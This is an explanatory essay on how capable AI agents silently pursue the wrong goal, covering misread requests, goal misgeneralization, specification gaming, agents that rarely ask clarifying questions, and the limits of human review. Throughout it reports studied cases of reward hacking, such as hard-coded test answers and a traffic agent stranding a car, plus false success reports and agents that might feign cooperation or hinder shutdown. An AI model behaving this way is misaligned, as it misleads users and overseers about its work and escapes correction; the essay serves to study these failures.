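# Undetected wrong-goal failures in capable AI agents and the limits of human oversight

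## What is a wrong-goal failure, and how does it differ from an ordinary mistake?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes many steps towards a goal, using tools and acting on files, accounts or other systems, with little human input between steps. A coding agent, for instance, reads a software project, edits its files, runs commands and reports back at the end. Often when an agent fails, a program crashes or a command returns an error, and anyone can see that something went wrong. In a wrong-goal failure, the agent competently pursues something other than what the people instructing it wanted. The resulting work can be tidy and functional, so a person who checks only whether it functions may accept it.

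*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of 20,574 coding sessions, describes a small case that it classifies as misread intent. A developer building a website for memes asked the agent, "could we paginate?" The agent agreed and said it would add pagination to the page of trending memes and make that page scrollable. It then built infinite scroll, which has no separate pages and keeps showing new items as the reader moves down. When the developer asked how to get to the next page, the agent replied that the site already had infinite scroll and that nobody needed to navigate by hand.

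The intended goal is what the people who built or instructed the agent want it to achieve, including what they left unsaid. Here, the developer probably wanted a row of numbered pages or a "next" button, but didn't say so. The word "paginate" is ambiguous because programmers also use it for a server that sends data in batches, which infinite scroll needs too. The agent could therefore fully satisfy one reading of the request.

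A proxy is a measurable stand-in for the intended goal, such as a test score or a reviewer's approval. An automated test that scrolls down and confirms that more memes load would be a proxy for what the developer wanted. Output review is supervision by inspecting the finished result to judge whether it is correct. Suppose a colleague reviews the new page knowing only that it was supposed to have "pagination". The colleague finds that the code is clean, scrolling loads more memes and nothing crashes, and approves the page without asking whether anyone wanted it to scroll.

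### Capability and aim

Whether a system is capable and whether it aims at the right thing are separate questions. *2-D Robustness* (Mikulik, 2019) considers both for trained systems in situations unlike their training. Such a system may break, or it may keep working skilfully towards an objective its designers did not choose. Both failures get the same low score on a single measure of robustness, meaning how well a system holds up in new conditions. Mikulik instead proposed two axes, roughly capability and alignment, where alignment is the match between the objective the system pursues and the one its designers intended. On the meme page, the two axes give four cases.

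| | Aims at page-by-page navigation | Aims at infinite scroll |
|---|---|---|
| **Capable** | Page buttons that work | A smooth infinite scroll that nobody asked for |
| **Not capable** | Page buttons that lead nowhere | A scroll that freezes or shows nothing |

The broken versions are obvious the first time someone uses them, whatever goal the agent was pursuing. The working page buttons are what the developer wanted. Only a capable agent with the wrong goal produces polished work that isn't what the developer wanted.

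Real agents rarely fall at the extremes of such a table. An agent can understand "paginate" perfectly and still build page buttons that skip every fiftieth meme, and a reviewer may well miss that too. More programming skill would make that bug less likely, but an agent building an infinite scroll instead would use the extra skill to build a better one. Skill at guessing what people mean would help, but that is skill at finding the goal. Mikulik concluded that, for some systems, people might prefer total confusion in new situations to competent pursuit of the wrong objective. A sufficiently capable agent pursuing the wrong objective might even hinder attempts to shut it down.

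Mikulik conceded that there was no obvious way to measure the two axes, and commenters on *2-D Robustness* pointed out that any failure could also be a success by an agent with unusual goals. A robot that takes a poor route could be a weak planner trying to arrive quickly or a flawless planner that wants exactly that route, and its behaviour fits both explanations. The reply was that observers nearly always have other evidence. People can often tell when a colleague is failing through incompetence, and researchers can prompt or retrain a model and see whether the fault goes away. That reply seems right for the meme page, where one follow-up question exposed the misunderstanding, but it helps less when nobody questions the agent's work.

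A capable agent can also end up with the wrong goal without misreading a request. In goal misgeneralization, a system learns a goal that matches the intended one in training but departs from it in new situations, where the system keeps its skills. Langosco di Langosco and Sharkey gave the first explicit experimental demonstrations in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In specification gaming, a system meets the stated or measured criterion but defeats the criterion's purpose. Researchers call this reward hacking when the criterion is a training reward.

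### Incompetence, open pursuit and concealment

In the pagination case, the AI system was good enough to do the task and wasn't lying, yet it handed over wrong work that looked right. People who hear of such a failure tend to suspect that the system was incapable or dishonest.

Another episode that Tang and colleagues describe looks more like incompetence. A developer asked an agent to deploy some code, and the agent joined its commands with a symbol that works in Bash but not in PowerShell, the command-line program the developer was using. PowerShell rejected the line at once, and the agent then ran the commands separately. The agent had the right goal throughout but made a mistake in carrying it out.

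The agent pursued the wrong goal openly on the meme page. Its plan included making the page scrollable, so an attentive reader could have objected before any code existed, and its later answer described the same design. Such a failure can go unnoticed without any concealment if the result is good of its kind and whoever checks it looks only at its quality. To conceal the failure, the agent would have needed some grasp that the developer wanted page buttons, and would have had to present the scroll in a way that kept the developer from finding out.

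*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, distinguishes mistakes from misalignment by whether the system knows it is acting against its developer's intent. The paper calls it a mistake when a system causes harm without realising it, as when an agent running a power grid overloads a transmission line because it is unaware that the line needs maintenance. It calls it misalignment when the system knowingly goes against the developer's intent, for example by giving confident answers that survive human scrutiny although the system "knows" they are incorrect. This definition of misalignment is broader than deception, because it includes harm that the system does not try to hide and stretches "knowing" to cover a bias that training has instilled like an instinct.

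Shah and colleagues expect mistakes to cause severe harm much less often than misalignment does, because standard safety engineering, such as testing, works well where there is no adversary. This is persuasive for the overloaded power line, which engineers can test for, but less so for a misunderstood purpose. Whoever writes the test must first understand the purpose, and an agent that takes "pagination" to mean scrolling will write tests for scrolling.

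*Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (Christiano, 2018) defines an AI system as aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. An assistant who buys apples because they think the operator likes them, when the operator prefers oranges, is therefore aligned but mistaken. The assistant has the right aim, which is to do whatever the operator wants, but has guessed wrongly what that aim requires. An aligned assistant would also consider whether to ask first, given how much the choice matters and how annoying the question would be, and could misjudge that too. Christiano thought it would be defensible to count the apples as an alignment failure, but preferred the narrower definition because the broader one includes problems that seemed less urgent and likely to need quite different techniques.

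The term "wrong-goal failure" is broader than a failure of alignment in Christiano's sense. It covers both a well-meaning assistant who buys apples when the supervisor wanted oranges and an agent whose training left it with some other aim. The term includes both because the supervisor who opens the bag finds good apples either way. The difference in motive matters later, when somebody objects. The well-meaning assistant goes back for oranges. An agent with a different aim may have no reason to change course, and if it can foresee a penalty, it has a reason to look cooperative. Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022) point out in *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* that such an agent would behave in training exactly like one that does what its designers intend.

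### Visible and silent failures

A failure is visible when it produces a crash, a failed test, nonsense or an admission of failure. Without any such signal, the failure is silent and the result looks like success. Whether a failure is silent depends on the checks in place, since one check can miss a failure that another easily catches.

In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) gave four models 50 real bug reports from open-source Python projects and let each model try every bug five times. GPT-5 submitted a patch in all 250 runs, but only 44% of them passed the projects' own tests, and on 19 of the 50 bugs all five patches failed. A dashboard that recorded only whether the agent had finished would have shown an operator no sign of these failures. Mehta calls them silent semantic failures, though anyone who runs the tests can detect them.

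Repeating the run would not have helped that operator much. GPT-5's five wrong patches for a given bug resembled one another far more than patches for unrelated bugs did, which Mehta takes as a sign that the agent made the same misreading each time. Some of this similarity is expected, since any two patches to the same piece of code will share some text. But the scores also suggest a repeated misreading, because on almost every task either all five runs passed or none did.

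*When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) catalogues failures in which agents passed the usual checks without meeting the security purpose of the task. Often the agent had renamed some variables or added a length check but left the vulnerable call in place, where a security specialist who looked for it would find it.

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) shows how much an agent's environment matters. Coding agents overlooked the error in their own reasoning in 76% of cases but still solved 72% of their tasks, because a failing test or an error message revealed what they had missed. Computer-use agents, which operate ordinary software in place of a person, usually noticed their mistakes but solved only 19% of their tasks. Their environment gave them much less feedback to help them fix a suspected error and confirm that the fix worked.

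Agents rely heavily on explicit error signals. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) sabotaged the tools used by six models, none of which were at the frontier by late 2026. The agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials when a tool returned an explicit error, but in only 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value, such as a number shifted by 20 to 60 percent. Even the lower figure overstates how well they detected sabotage, because they also reported problems in 26.8% of trials without any. Prompting the agents to check each result made no difference. These were not wrong-goal failures, since the agents were pursuing the right goal with bad information, but they were still silent.

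In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) use the term "silent mismatch" for cases where the AI system addresses a goal other than the user's, but plausibly enough that neither side flags it. They had a language model label 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. It marked 63% of them as failures of some kind, and 79% of those failures as invisible, meaning the user gave no overt sign of a problem. Some of those users may still have noticed the problem. The most common pattern among the invisible failures was a user leaving abruptly, and a user who leaves in disgust has noticed the failure even though the transcript doesn't show it. In conversations with more than one user message, the invisible share dropped to 50%. By contrast, Tang and colleagues counted a misreading only when the developer objected in the chat, so their data omit unnoticed misreadings,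 such as when a developer happily accepts the wrong kind of pagination.

Sometimes a failure goes unnoticed because of the agent's own report. A false success is a report that a task is complete when the state of the world shows that it is not, such as an announcement that a website is live when its address leads nowhere. Overclaiming is reporting work that the agent's own record shows it did not do, such as a test run that does not appear in its log. A wrong-goal failure can occur without either, as with the agent that made the meme page, which did build what it said it had built.

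Anyone can tell that a web address is dead by visiting it, but a hard-to-check task has no clear test of success, and even experts judge the results unreliably. Scalable oversight usually refers to methods meant to let people supervise AI work they could not judge unaided.

### Wiener's warning

The worry is older than today's agents. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, described it in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (*Science*, 1960), at a time when a checkers program could learn to beat its programmer in 10 to 20 hours. Wiener granted that people might in principle understand everything such a machine does. But because machines act faster than people can follow, human criticism may come long after it has stopped mattering, just as a driver may decide to brake after the car has already hit a wall.

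An off switch does not solve this, because the operator also has to know when to use it. Wiener compared the problem to ataxia, in which a patient's muscles may be sound but the patient cannot stand because they have no sense of their body's position. He concluded that where people cannot step in before the action is complete, they need to be certain beforehand that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". Arthur Samuel, the computer scientist behind IBM's checkers program, later compared the 1960 essay unfavorably with an earlier paper of Wiener's, which he praised as level-headed, in comments headed *The Future of Automatic Machinery*.

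Not all of Wiener's examples depend on speed. One is a war machine that learns from war games. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country actually wants, the machine may win on points at the cost of national survival. Another is a bottle factory that runs for maximum productivity and bankrupts its owner, who learns too late that production should have stopped six months earlier. The factory runs slowly enough for a person to follow, but the delay in discovering the problem ruins the owner. Until then, the number of bottles, which is the proxy, looks excellent. The developer who asked for pagination discovered the problem within one message, by trying to turn the page.

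## How does an agent come to pursue the wrong goal?

The agent on the meme site went wrong because "paginate" can mean two things, and a clearer request would have prevented the mistake. Other agents acquire the wrong goal in training. Their training may have rewarded two goals equally, so that they could learn either one, or it may have rewarded something its designers did not want. The finished work can look much the same in all these cases, but different people have to fix the problem.

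### Misread requests

Tang and colleagues counted cases where coding agents misread requests, using logs from 1,639 software projects that developers had published or agreed to share. A language model, GPT-5.4, read each session as a whole and listed 29,896 candidate episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to what it did. A second pass by the same model discarded almost half of them, for instance where the first pass had flagged something the developer had not complained about, leaving 16,118. Two experts checked a sample of 200 and accepted 93% as genuine.

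Agents misread the developer's intent in 26.95% of the 16,118 episodes, or about 4,300. Tang and colleagues traced 44.10% of these misreadings, about 1,900, to an underspecified prompt, where the developer had left out something that mattered, such as how far a change should reach. Something had already gone wrong in every episode, so these figures do not mean that agents misread a quarter of all requests. The figure for causes is less reliable than the figure for misreadings, because a log often doesn't show why an agent did what it did. The two human annotators agreed on the cause in only 65% of the cases they both labelled, and the model's labels matched their final verdict in 72%.

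Clearer prompts would have prevented only some of these problems, because the most common complaint, in 38.33% of episodes, was that the agent had broken an explicit constraint. Developers told agents to stop asking for confirmation, or to mark a task as done only after approval, and the agents carried on as before.

The main limit of Tang and colleagues' study is that it omits failures to which no developer objected, and these may well be worse than average. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), Mittal, Neville and colleagues asked 73 experienced users about 23 kinds of failure that people had reported on Reddit. Users thought the more severe failures were harder to notice, and those who had never experienced a failure thought it less noticeable than those who had. These are impressions, and nobody tested what the users would actually catch. But if the impressions are right, a count based on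 complaints will disproportionately miss serious failures. Tang and colleagues found that in 90.50% of their episodes developers lost only effort and trust, with no damage to the software or anything else. That share is probably lower among failures that nobody complained about.

### Asking and guessing

An agent that doesn't know which kind of pagination a developer wants could ask. Several groups have tested whether agents ask, usually by removing information from a task's complete instructions.

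In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) deleted one or two details from tasks that agents could already do. Claude Opus 4.5 could solve all of the original tool-use tasks within three attempts, but it solved only 60.5% with one detail missing and 38.7% with two missing. When it could ask a simulated user questions, those scores rose by 13.2 and 41.9 percentage points. The drop is partly due to selection, since half of the altered tasks were ones that agents had failed every time in earlier trials. Vague phrases such as "the file" often led agents to make confident wrong assumptions, whereas omitting a detail entirely sometimes made them notice that something was missing. "Could we paginate?" is a vague request of this kind because it sounds complete.

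Some gaps in a task's instructions only appear once the work is under way. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 tasks built around such gaps. One database task asks for a count of "quick pit stops" without defining how quick a stop has to be. Given all the missing information, four leading models of early 2026 solved 86% to 91% of the database tasks. When they had to find the gaps and ask about them, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, solved 39.3% and the worst, GPT-5.3-Codex, solved 5.3%. On the software engineering tasks, no model solved more than 9.4%. The GPT models seldom asked questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked more on the database tasks, but often about the wrong things.

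Those scores are low partly because Trinh and colleagues designed the tasks so that guessing would rarely work. Each task had three to five gaps, an agent had to fill all of them to pass, and the researchers removed any task that models could pass more than 5% of the time without asking. In ordinary work a guess is often right, and newer models may do better. Still, the agents mostly acted on their own assumptions, even though they had a tool for asking questions and good reason to use it.

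Agents that do ask for clarification tend to ask late. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent that spends 30 steps building a table by calendar quarter before it learns that the user meant fiscal quarters. To measure the effect of such delays, they withheld a detail and then supplied it at a fixed point in the run. On tool-use tasks where the goal was unclear, agents succeeded at least once in three tries on 78% of tasks when the detail arrived a tenth of the way through, 50% when it arrived at three tenths, and 39% when it arrived at seven tenths. The last figure was no better than the 40% they achieved without ever learning the detail. Information about which data to use remained helpful for longer, until about the halfway point.

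Gulati and colleagues also ran 100 sessions with each of three models, which could ask questions at any time. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 first asked 43% of the way through and Claude halfway through, too late for an answer about the goal to help much.

### Why guessing pays

Agents come to pursue the wrong goal partly because of how people score them. Most benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, supply full instructions and score only the result. Trinh and colleagues point out that an agent that correctly guesses a missing requirement scores the same as one that asked. Suppose an agent has a 30% chance of reading a request correctly, and a correct result earns one point. Guessing then earns 0.3 points on average, while asking earns nothing if nobody is there to answer, as is usually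 the case in an automated test. An agent trained on such scores learns to guess even when it will probably be wrong. *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) describes a similar effect in language models, where fine-tuning that rewards correct answers improves reasoning but can also encourage models to invent missing information when a question has no answer.

Guessing is sometimes the right choice, though. Every question interrupts somebody and holds up the work, and an agent that asks about everything is hardly worth having. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) treats the decision as a comparison between the expected value of acting now and the expected value of acting after an answer, less the cost of the question. In the simplest case, let *p* be the chance that the agent's guess is right, *L* the loss if it is wrong and *c* the cost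 of asking. If the answer would settle the matter, asking is worthwhile when

(1 − *p*) × *L* > *c*.

If the user can easily correct the result afterwards, *L* is small and the agent may do best to go ahead without asking. On the meme page, a wrong guess somewhat irritated the developer, who had to make a second request. But *L* stays small only if the user notices the mistake, because otherwise nobody corrects it and the whole loss remains. An agent that counts on being corrected will therefore ask too rarely when its mistakes are hard to see.

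Training can help. When Trinh and colleagues rewarded a mid-sized model for asking about real gaps and penalised it for irrelevant questions, it got better at both asking questions and doing the tasks.

In *Asking What Matters* (2026), a model trained to ask questions about software tasks matched GPT-5's results with an average of 3.0 questions per task instead of 5.1. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) reports a larger gain. With a patient simulated user and a set number of questions, a model recovered 78.2% of the missing details after training, up from 27.7% before. But when the model chose how many questions to ask, it stopped too early and missed some details.

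Models may not get better at asking clarifying questions as their general abilities improve. *ClarifyCodeBench* (2026) found that extra reasoning helps models write code from complete requirements more than it helps them ask useful questions about incomplete ones. Simulated users also make the problem easier than it is in practice, because they always know the answer, while a real developer may not have decided yet.

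### Goals that training did not tell apart

Agents can also learn to ask unnecessary questions. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) gave a language model called Gopher ten sample dialogues in which a computer asks for the values of two unknowns, then works out a sum such as *x* + *y* − 3. When they gave Gopher the sum 6 + 2, it asked, "What's 6?" The samples fit a rule of asking for any value you don't know, but they fit a rule of asking at least one question before answering equally well. Gopher's behaviour matched the second rule.

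This is a small example of goal misgeneralization. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) defines the term for reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and training makes the well-rewarded ones more likely. Under this definition, goal misgeneralization occurs when a system gets low reward in a new environment because it capably pursues something other than the intended goal. Shah and colleagues extend the definition to any learning system and require that the system be able to do the intended task in the new setting, perhaps after a little retraining or with a better prompt. Otherwise, the failure is one of skill. Both definitions require only that the system's behaviour fit a goal, not that the system hold one "in mind".

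Commenters on Mikulik's two axes objected that any failure fits some sufficiently odd goal. Langosco and colleagues address the same problem by comparing two probabilities. They estimate how likely the agent's path would be if it were seeking a goal, averaged over many possible goals, and how likely the path would be if the agent were following a fixed set of reflexes. If the goal-seeking account makes the path more likely and the reward is low, they count the case as goal misgeneralization. In a small grid, paths that led efficiently to the wrong square got a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, compared with 0.07 for paths that wandered at random until they hit a memorised route. The calculation quickly becomes impractical for larger systems, so for today's agents it is more useful for clarifying the concept than for classifying particular failures.

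The best-known demonstration uses CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left, gets past enemies and obstacles, and earns points only for reaching a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on levels that always had the coin at the far right, next to a wall. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent still dodged the enemies but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The reward was correct throughout, but getting the coin and going right had required the same moves in training.

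The researchers made the wall permeable to find out whether the agent was heading for the wall or just heading right. The agent ran straight through it in all 114 cases where it got that far. Yet the part of the agent that estimates how promising a situation is gave its highest values to positions just before the wall. Two parts of one small network had learned different substitutes for the coin. Placing the coin at random in only 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

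Shah and colleagues describe the other classic case, which nobody planned. An agent had to visit five coloured spheres in an order it did not know, gaining points for the correct next sphere and losing points for a wrong one. In training, a partner often visited the spheres in the correct order, and the agent learned to follow it. The researchers then swapped in a partner that always chose a wrong sphere. Over 100 trials, the agent kept following and scored far worse than an agent moving at random, although it could observe the points it was losing. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and lost far fewer points.

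These experiments are now dated. They used small game-playing networks and an early language model, and Shah and colleagues say they designed many of their examples to produce the effect. The examples show that an agent can learn the wrong goal, but they give little indication of how often this happens in agents that people use.

### Newer work on which goal an agent learns

A few unusual cases in training, such as the 2% of levels that can fix CoinRun, are not always enough to prevent an agent from learning the wrong goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) shows when they are not. For example, a mouse might be trained to find cheese that lies in the corner in all but one of every 1,000 mazes, with scores from 0 to 1. A mouse that always heads for the corner then loses at most 0.001 points on average. Real training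 never finds the perfect strategy, and if it accepts any strategy within 0.01 of the best average score, it can accept this one. The paper's first theorem generalises this result. When the cases that reveal the wrong goal are rarer than the margin of error in training, a strategy that pursues that goal can count as nearly optimal. The theorem does not predict that training will find such a strategy, only that a nearly optimal average score does not rule it out.

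Their alternative is to train against the worst case. Regret is the gap between an agent's score in a given maze and the best possible score there. An adversary looks for mazes where the regret is largest, and the agent trains on those. If the mouse ignores the cheese, the adversary moves the cheese away from the corner until ignoring it greatly lowers the mouse's score. A second theorem guarantees that an agent whose worst regret is small will do nearly as well as possible on any mixture of those mazes. In experiments, current methods of this kind resisted goal misgeneralization better than ordinary training, but sometimes still produced it.

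Abdel Sadek and colleagues state that the guarantee depends on trainers being able to create the revealing situations and on the reward being correct in them. Both conditions are easy to meet in a maze. But no one can generate every situation that matters for an agent that will handle other people's email and accounts, and the reward is most likely to be wrong in the unusual ones.

Large models also go through several stages of training, each with its own aims. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied how such stages combine in over 100 training pipelines. They trained agents in a maze to reach an object of a certain colour and shape, such as a red cross, and then retrained most of them on a second object. Afterwards they gave each agent a choice between two objects, using 276 pairs and 100 mazes per pair.

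The agents chose fairly consistently, even between objects they had never encountered. Brown and Young gave each object a score based on three quarters of an agent's choices, and those scores correctly predicted its more frequent choice in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. Preferences from the first training stage persisted after the second, even for features that the second goal lacked. When the two goals shared a feature, reversing the order of the stages could change the final preferences considerably. An agent's most recent training goal was therefore not enough to predict what it would pursue. It is still unknown whether the same regularities hold in a large language model, as these agents only navigated mazes.

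### Rewards that measure the wrong thing

Unlike the cases so far, where the agent learned the wrong goal from a correct reward, specification gaming occurs when the reward itself is wrong and the agent does well by it. Suppose a company wants an agent that can write a function to sort any list of numbers. It gives a reward of 1 if the function passes five tests and 0 if it fails. In some attempts the agent writes a real sorting routine. In others it writes a function that recognises the five test lists and returns stored answers. Both receive a reward of 1 because the reward depends only on passing the five tests, which the company assumed would require sorting.

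*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) offers a toy model that helps to show which behaviour training favours. The model treats a system as a mixture of fixed behaviours and lets training change only their shares. Each behaviour receives a push equal to its current share multiplied by the difference between its reward and the average reward. Suppose an agent stores answers in 30% of attempts, really sorts in 10% and writes broken code in 60%. The first two behaviours earn a reward of 1 and broken code earns 0, so the average is 0.4. Storing answers gets a push of 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, while real sorting gets 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06. Broken code dies out, and the shortcut's lead over real sorting keeps growing even though both earn full marks. Training therefore entrenches the shortcut if it is easier to find at the start.

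The same thing can happen with any proxy. Rewarding an agent for a reviewer's approval rewards work that looks finished, whether or not it is, and a more capable agent may find shortcuts that a weaker one would miss.

Langosco and colleagues point out that an agent gaming its reward scores highly on it, whereas an agent with a misgeneralized goal scores poorly once circumstances change. A company that kept measuring the reward after release could therefore catch the CoinRun agent, whose score collapses when the coin moves. But rerunning the same five tests would never catch the agent with the stored answers.

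In real cases, it isn't always clear whether the reward was faulty or the system generalised badly from a sound one. InstructGPT, an early model that OpenAI trained to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice when someone asked how to steal from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues suggest that its training may have included few harmful questions, so the feedback was equally consistent with "be informative" and "be informative when it does no harm". But its raters were told to put helpfulness first and may have preferred the harmful answer, in which case the reward itself was at fault. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that designers can specify a goal imperfectly and the system can then also generalise badly from it.

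### Good scores in training

However the wrong goal arises, the training record can look excellent. Barzdukas and colleagues built a deliberately artificial example by teaching a small language model to answer multiple-choice questions as one of two characters. "Alice" answers correctly when a question is labeled A and refuses when it is labeled B, while "Bob" does the reverse. The questions under the two labels are identical. At first the model played each character about half the time.

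The researchers then rewarded correct answers only to questions with label A. Accuracy on those questions rose from 0.40 to 0.63, so anyone watching the training would have seen steady improvement. On the same questions with label B, accuracy fell from 0.40 to zero because training had selected Alice, who refuses those questions, not because the model had lost the ability to answer them. The pattern also appeared in other models, including one 27 times as large.

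In another version the labels were years. Training on tasks marked 2025 improved the model on those tasks, but it still performed poorly on tasks marked 2026 and 2027, and further training on the 2026 tasks did not improve its performance on the 2027 ones. A developer who kept retraining on last year's work would always be a year behind. Barzdukas and colleagues planted these behaviours and do not expect natural failures to resemble them closely, but the experiment shows that a model's scores can be good and improving even though it will refuse the next batch of the same work.

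### Who could fix it

An agent might run past the coin to the end of the level for different reasons, and each needs a different fix. Perhaps a player told it to "finish the level" and assumed that this included getting the coin. The player can fix that by asking for the coin explicitly. Perhaps the coin was always at the end of the level in training. The CoinRun agent takes no instructions, so the trainers have to fix this by putting coins in other places. Or perhaps the designers rewarded the agent for distance travelled. Moving the coins wouldn't help then, because the agent would still earn full reward by running past them, so the designers have to change the reward.

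In practice, users need help from the agent and the company that trains it. The developer who wrote "paginate" had no reason to think the word was ambiguous, and people can't add details they don't realize they left out. The agent could have asked what the developer meant, but whether agents ask depends on how companies train and score them.

Trainers find it hard to vary everything in training that might matter later, because some of those things have never changed before. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learned before the COVID-19 pandemic to arrange a woman's meetings with her friends. She had always met them in restaurants, so it learned to book restaurants and kept doing so when she wanted video calls. Its trainers could have prevented this with a few examples of video calls, if they had foreseen that she might one day stop going out.

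## How does failure change as agents become more capable?

The assistant that books restaurants for a woman who wants video calls has the wrong goal but pursues it competently. A clumsier assistant might have failed to get a table, and she would have noticed the problem straight away. People who worry about wrong-goal failures often generalise from cases like this. They expect that as systems become more capable, failures will become rarer but harder to notice, because the results will look plausible.

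Even if they are right, stronger agents aren't necessarily riskier to use. An agent can fail less often while more of its failures go unnoticed, and whether its users are better off depends on the numbers. The numbers that follow are invented.

Suppose a company gives 1,000 tasks to a weak agent, which fails 400 of them. In 90% of those failures, something crashes or the output is nonsense, so the company throws out 360 results and accepts the other 640, including 40 that are wrong. It then gives the same tasks to a stronger agent, which fails only 100, and half of those failures are obvious. The company throws out 50 results and accepts 950, including 50 that are wrong.

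| | Weak agent | Stronger agent |
|---|---|---|
| Failed tasks | 400 | 100 |
| Visible failures | 360 | 50 |
| Silent errors | 40 | 50 |
| Silent share of failures | 10% | 50% |
| Accepted results | 640 | 950 |
| Share of accepted results that are wrong | 6.3% | 5.3% |

The silent share of failures has risen fivefold, but each result that the company accepts is slightly less likely to be wrong. In general, if an agent fails a fraction *f* of its tasks and a fraction *s* of those failures are silent, the share of accepted work that is wrong is

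*fs* / (1 − *f*(1 − *s*)).

The stronger agent's advantage here is small. If 60 of its 100 failures were silent, the company would accept 60 errors among 960 results, an error rate of 6.25%, the same as the weak agent's. If more were silent, its accepted work would be less reliable than the weak agent's, although there would be much more of it.

Visible failures also become a worse guide to hidden ones. A manager who compared the two agents by their visible failures would see a drop from 360 to 50 and might conclude that the new agent was seven times as reliable, even though errors in the accepted work had risen by a quarter.

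### Better at the proxy, worse at the goal

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) made an early systematic study of what happens when agents with a faulty reward become more capable. They used four simulated settings: road traffic, a city's response to COVID-19, insulin doses for a patient with diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. For each setting they defined a true reward, which represented what the designers wanted, and trained agents on proxies that differed from it, using nine proxies in all. They made the agents more capable mainly by enlarging their neural networks, by factors of 100 to 10,000, but in some settings they also trained the agents for longer or gave them finer control or better information.

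In the best-known case, cars from a ramp have to merge onto a highway. The agent controls some of the cars, and simulated human drivers control the rest. The designers want short journeys, but the proxy rewards a high average speed. Agents with small networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp and never merged.

An example with invented numbers shows why this raises the proxy score. Suppose there are nine cars on the highway and one on the ramp. If the tenth car merges, all ten slow to 80 kilometres an hour, so the average speed is 80. If it stays on the ramp, nine cars travel at 100 and one at zero, so the average is 90. The second outcome scores higher on the proxy, even though one driver is stuck on the ramp.

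The small networks were no better aligned than the large ones. They received the same reward but hadn't found a way to exploit it. At a certain size, the behaviour changed abruptly, with the proxy score jumping and the true reward falling sharply. Pan and colleagues call this a phase transition. More capable agents did worse on the true reward under five of the nine proxies they tested, and four of those five showed this kind of abrupt change. Extending the trend from the smaller networks would not have predicted it.

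The stopped car would have been a silent failure on a dashboard that showed only average speed, because the average would have looked good. A camera pointed at the ramp would have shown it. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad agents automatically by comparing their actions with those of a smaller agent that people had already judged acceptable. Each of their detectors did little better than chance on at least one task.

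More capability did not always hurt. In Riverraid, one proxy rewarded the agent for staying alive while shooting as little as possible. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and passed more checkpoints, so they also scored more points in the actual game. But some agents exploited a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level, where it could survive indefinitely without shooting.

The traffic example is also extreme, because it is the only case Pan and colleagues report in which the proxy and the true reward were negatively correlated (one tended to fall as the other rose). In other cases, agents gamed proxies that usually tracked the true reward well. This is more worrying, since those are the proxies a careful designer would choose.

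Some of the other failures are debatable. In the diabetes simulation, larger networks protected the patient's health better but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues count this as misalignment because they took the true goal to be the lowest expected cost for a patient with little money. A doctor might call that agent a success. In the COVID-19 simulation, larger networks imposed restrictions early and kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low, but were marked down for the political damage of acting before the public could see a crisis. These results still show that a better optimiser can move further from a goal its reward leaves out, though people may disagree about whether that goal should have been included.

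All of these agents were small networks that each learned one simulated task from scratch. Their results show that a more capable agent can do worse on the true goal, but not how often this happens in agents built on language models.

### Refusals and plausible answers

When a language model can't answer a question, it can decline to answer, which makes the failure visible, or it can make something up. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) compares early models with later ones that were bigger and had more training in following instructions. The early models often avoided questions they couldn't handle, while the later ones did so less and more often gave wrong answers that sounded sensible. People checking the answers frequently overlooked these errors.

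People who watch a system solve hard problems tend to trust it with easy ones, but these models could fail on easy problems too, so users couldn't avoid errors by giving a model only simple work. Wout Schellaert, one of the researchers, concluded in AlphaGalileo's *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable* that user supervision would not solve the problem, because people rely on the models too much and fail to recognise wrong results.

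Zhou and colleagues later collected dozens of examples of newer systems, including OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, still answering questions beyond their abilities. The examples were anecdotal, and those systems are now more than two years old.

*AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge in fields such as law, health and software, provides more recent results. Artificial Analysis, the independent AI testing company that runs it, reports a "hallucination rate", which is wrong answers as a share of all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. If a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 10 wrong and declines the other 30, its rate is 10 out of 40, or 25%. The rate measures how often a model guesses wrongly when it could have admitted that it didn't know.

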